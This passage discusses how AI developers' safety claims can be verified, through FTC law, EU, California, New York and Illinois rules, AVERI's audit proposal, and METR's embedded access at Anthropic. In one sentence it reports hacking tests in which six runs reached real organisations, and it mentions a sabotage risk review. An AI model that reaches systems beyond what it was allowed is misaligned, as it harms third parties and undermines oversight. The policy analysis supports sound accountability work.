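Brinsa (2026) argues in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* that system cards and incident logs are starting to look like evidence. This is a commentator's reading of existing law, and the FTC has not said that it treats safety statements as evidence. When Brinsa wrote in early October, the agency had not said which products or period it was examining, or whether it was preparing a case about deception, unfairness or both. The New York Post had reported that the FTC was drafting demands for documents and testimony, but Brinsa had seen no report that it had sent them. An investigation also does not establish that anyone broke the law.

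His reading is still plausible. The FTC can act against a statement or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. Its policy on advertising also requires companies to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they publish it. If that policy applied to "the model refused 98.6% of 5,000 harmful requests", the developer would need to have the supporting records when it published the claim and could not rely on a test it ran later.

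The main uncertainty is which documents count as advertising. Brinsa points out that telling a business customer that agents run in contained environments might count, but a false statement in a test prompt, such as telling Claude that it had no internet access, does not. A launch page aimed at customers seems more likely to count than a technical appendix, even if both repeat the same figure. A long system card falls in between.

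Legal risk could therefore push developers to publish either more or less. A cautious company might replace exact claims with vague ones, because "we take safety seriously" is very hard to disprove. But the FTC can still demand documents that the company never published. Declining to run a test is also risky. Brinsa notes that the FTC's statement on unfair practices mentions sellers who withhold important information or fail to generate it.

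Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection, or "safe harbours", for good-faith safety research and auditing, as long as the auditors follow established good practice and the protection leaves no gap in liability. Such protection would help the people who inspect the records more than the companies that publish them. A developer would have more reason to be open if courts and regulators also gave it credit for correcting a published score quickly and keeping the old figure visible.

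### What the law requires

Laws in Europe and the United States now require large developers to document some of their safety work. The laws differ in how much of the evidence they cover and who can see it.

| Rule | Evidence most relevant to a safety claim | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The testing process and evaluation results | Officials, on request |
| EU code of practice | Methods, results and sample transcripts | The EU's AI Office, with summaries for the public in some cases |
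| California's SB 53 | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | The public |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework and reports of serious incidents | The public sees the framework; officials receive the reports |
| Illinois' SB 315 | An independent audit every year from 2028 | The auditor |

The EU AI Act requires companies that supply general-purpose models to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. They must give it to the authorities on request, but they don't have to publish it. For the most capable models, they must also test for serious risks and document their attempts to break the safeguards.

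A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. The report must explain how the company ran and scored its evaluations, how it tried to bring out the model's full abilities, and what the results were. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more.

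This comes closer than the other rules to requiring a link between a claim and its runs, but five samples reveal little about rare failures. In the refusal test, there is a 93% chance that all five would be refusals (0.986⁵). To see more samples, the AI Office would have to use its right to ask for them. The public sees even less, because signatories have to publish only summaries, and only when these are needed to assess or reduce the risks. Signatories may also remove commercially sensitive material before publishing.

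California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires more disclosure. Before releasing a new frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outsiders took part. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe the redactions, explain them as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

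That prohibition may improve provenance more than the duty to publish summaries does, because a developer accused of misleading the public would want records showing that its statement was reasonable when made. But the law doesn't specify what those records must contain, and a summary can comply without identifying any runs.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep enough detail about their tests and results for a third party to repeat the testing procedure. After negotiations with the governor, amendments replaced much of the text with wording modelled on California's law, which has no such requirement. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

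Illinois has taken a different route with SB 315. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026 that the bill was the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor testing a claim would have good reason to ask for the runs behind it, but whether auditors do so will depend on the standards they follow.

None of these laws requires a developer to link each published safety claim to the specific runs that support it. They regulate documents, assessments and incidents, so a company could comply with all of them and still give readers of its system card only a one-sentence claim and a number.

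### AVERI's proposal for private audits

If much of the chain has to stay private, the public could rely on trusted outsiders to inspect it. Companies already open their accounts to financial auditors, who publish an opinion but not the underlying records. Brundage and colleagues want a similar system for AI, which they call frontier AI auditing. Third parties with deep, secure access to non-public information would rigorously verify developers' safety and security claims and compare their practices with relevant standards. Brundage works at AVERI, one of the organisations in the Gemini pilot.

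Under the proposal, auditors would examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They would look at the whole organisation, including models that the company uses only internally, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Brundage and colleagues argue that testing one component in isolation can give a false impression, because harm can come from how components interact.

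They propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At lower levels, the auditor depends heavily on what the company provides and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At higher levels, the auditor assumes less and examines more of the company. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out deception serious enough to matter. In the refusal test, an auditor at a low level might check the logs that the developer handed over, while one at the highest level would also have to rule out that the developer had hidden runs with worse results.

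Brundage and colleagues consider the first level the best of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider the third and fourth not yet feasible, so by their own account no auditor can currently rule out serious deception by the company under audit. That is a major limitation if audits are meant to replace public evidence.

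Each audit finding would also list its assumptions and lapse automatically if one of them stopped being true. Models, filters and instructions change so often that a correct finding may become misleading within days or weeks. An expiry condition would have helped with Claim 2 of Anthropic's Risk Report, which the company published before it had reviewed the UK AISI transcripts.

Financial auditing also has a conflict of interest, since the company under audit usually pays the auditor and may look for one that is easy to please. For AI auditing, Brundage and colleagues recommend public disclosure of financial relationships, standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditing firms. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be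 modeled on the US board that oversees the firms that audit public companies.

Developers need a reason to accept all this. Governments could require audits before they buy AI systems, particularly for health and defence, and insurers could ask for them before covering AI risks. These incentives might spread faster than legislation, since a developer that wants a large contract has to meet the customer's terms. They would be weaker for models that a developer uses only internally.

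### Anthropic's grant of access to METR

Anthropic has begun a narrower experiment, giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to this in September 2026, and Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started with a team from METR. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and has had early discussions with Hugging Face and others.

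EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has given six METR employees equipment, desks and about the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessors have. METR is allowed to publish its findings, and Anthropic says it cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in categories defined in advance, but it also decides what falls into each category, so it could apply one such as "commercially sensitive" narrowly or broadly.

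METR's earlier reviews suggest that access can lead to real criticism. For a review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, METR (2025) had access to existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read an unredacted version of the report and commented on the redactions as well as the argument.

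In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey of how staff used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its question wording and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR probably would not have published these criticisms if its only purpose were to reassure the public.

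The critics worry mainly about what would happen in a more serious dispute. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some such employees. SE Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

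METR took no payment for the autumn assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse data. Working unpaid removes the most obvious conflict of interest but not the social one. METR also needs Anthropic's cooperation to do this kind of work, and it could lose access if it became too troublesome. Its May review shows that it will criticise an argument, but it hasn't yet had to tell the public that Anthropic should stop a project worth billions of dollars.

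Anthropic has compared the arrangement to that of bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee. The evaluators have desks and daily contact with the company, as examiners do, but they lack examiners' legal powers. A bank can't lawfully refuse to show its examiners the books. During METR's autumn assessment, Anthropic could decline individual requests, although Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. Anthropic aims to have a proposal ready by 15 December 2026 on government support for such evaluators, covering their funding, access and independence. The most direct way to address the difference in legal powers would be to give evaluators a legal right to see records.

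### Access is not evidence

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, raises another objection. Leading companies had already promised to let outside evaluators in, but an evaluator can have a desk, a login and helpful colleagues and still learn little that supports a safety claim.

For its autumn assessment, METR had benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and conversations with researchers who could explain them. Even so, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very uncertain. One set of benchmark scores suggested that Anthropic's progress was 1.9 times its earlier rate, but other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

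Some of the evidence insiders offer is weak. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made their own work about 12 times faster on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and estimated that the company's models were improving at about twice the old rate. An employee may write code 12 times faster but still wait just as long for a training run to finish. An evaluator who simply repeated what insiders believed would have misled the public.

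METR also worked only from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. That was reasonable for a study of research speed, but records and interviews would be a poor basis for claims about how those models behave.

Who chooses the evidence matters as much as how much of it there is. If a developer chooses 300 transcripts for an evaluator to read, they show very little about the rest. If the evaluator instead draws 300 at random from a complete list of runs, the sample has about a 95% chance of including a problem that affects 1% of runs. It could still easily miss much rarer problems. Anthropic's first review of its hacking tests found that six of 141,006 runs had reached real organisations. A random sample of 300 would have had only about a 1.3% chance of including any of those six, so the evaluator would also need to be able to search the whole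 collection.

Access provides evidence for a claim when the evaluator uses it to run a check that the claim could have failed, and records that check. For the refusal test, the evaluator could publish how many transcripts it regraded, how it chose them, how many errors it found, and any requests that the developer refused. According to EconoTimes, Solaiman said that evaluators need expertise suited to the system, and that someone who tests a model without its harness may misjudge the whole agent. She added that repeating a test may require the weights, which even an embedded evaluator may not be able to use freely.

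### Public disclosure or trusted inspection?

Public readers, including rivals, journalists and hostile researchers, are more independent than any embedded team because they need nothing from the developer. They can examine a published transcript without worrying about being invited back, but their independence is of limited use if the developer decides what they can see. A reviewer inside the company has much better evidence but more reasons to stay on good terms with the developer.

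Trusted inspection covers more of the chain than public disclosure. An embedded evaluator may see training records, unreleased models and dangerous transcripts, most of which will never be public. But few people get this access. METR has six staff inside one company, while thousands of people can search published transcripts for odd cases that nobody thought to look for. Public disclosure also covers many companies at once if they report the same things, whereas each private arrangement has its own terms.

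Publication and private review differ most in what the public can check. Readers can recount the refusals themselves if a developer publishes its run logs and grading rules, but if a trusted outsider inspects them privately, readers can check only the outsider's reputation, method and stated limits. METR acknowledged this in November, writing that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". If two reviewers with private access disagreed about a threshold, the public couldn't tell who was right.

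Private inspection and publication suit different links in the chain. Training data, weights and dangerous transcripts are good candidates for private inspection because publishing them has serious drawbacks. Test settings, counts of excluded runs, grading rules and hashes are easy and mostly harmless to publish, so a private review is not a good reason to leave them out. An outside reviewer could combine the two approaches by publishing the hash of each private record it examined beside the claim that the record supports. The public still couldn't read the record, but a later auditor, court or regulator could confirm that it was looking at the same one.
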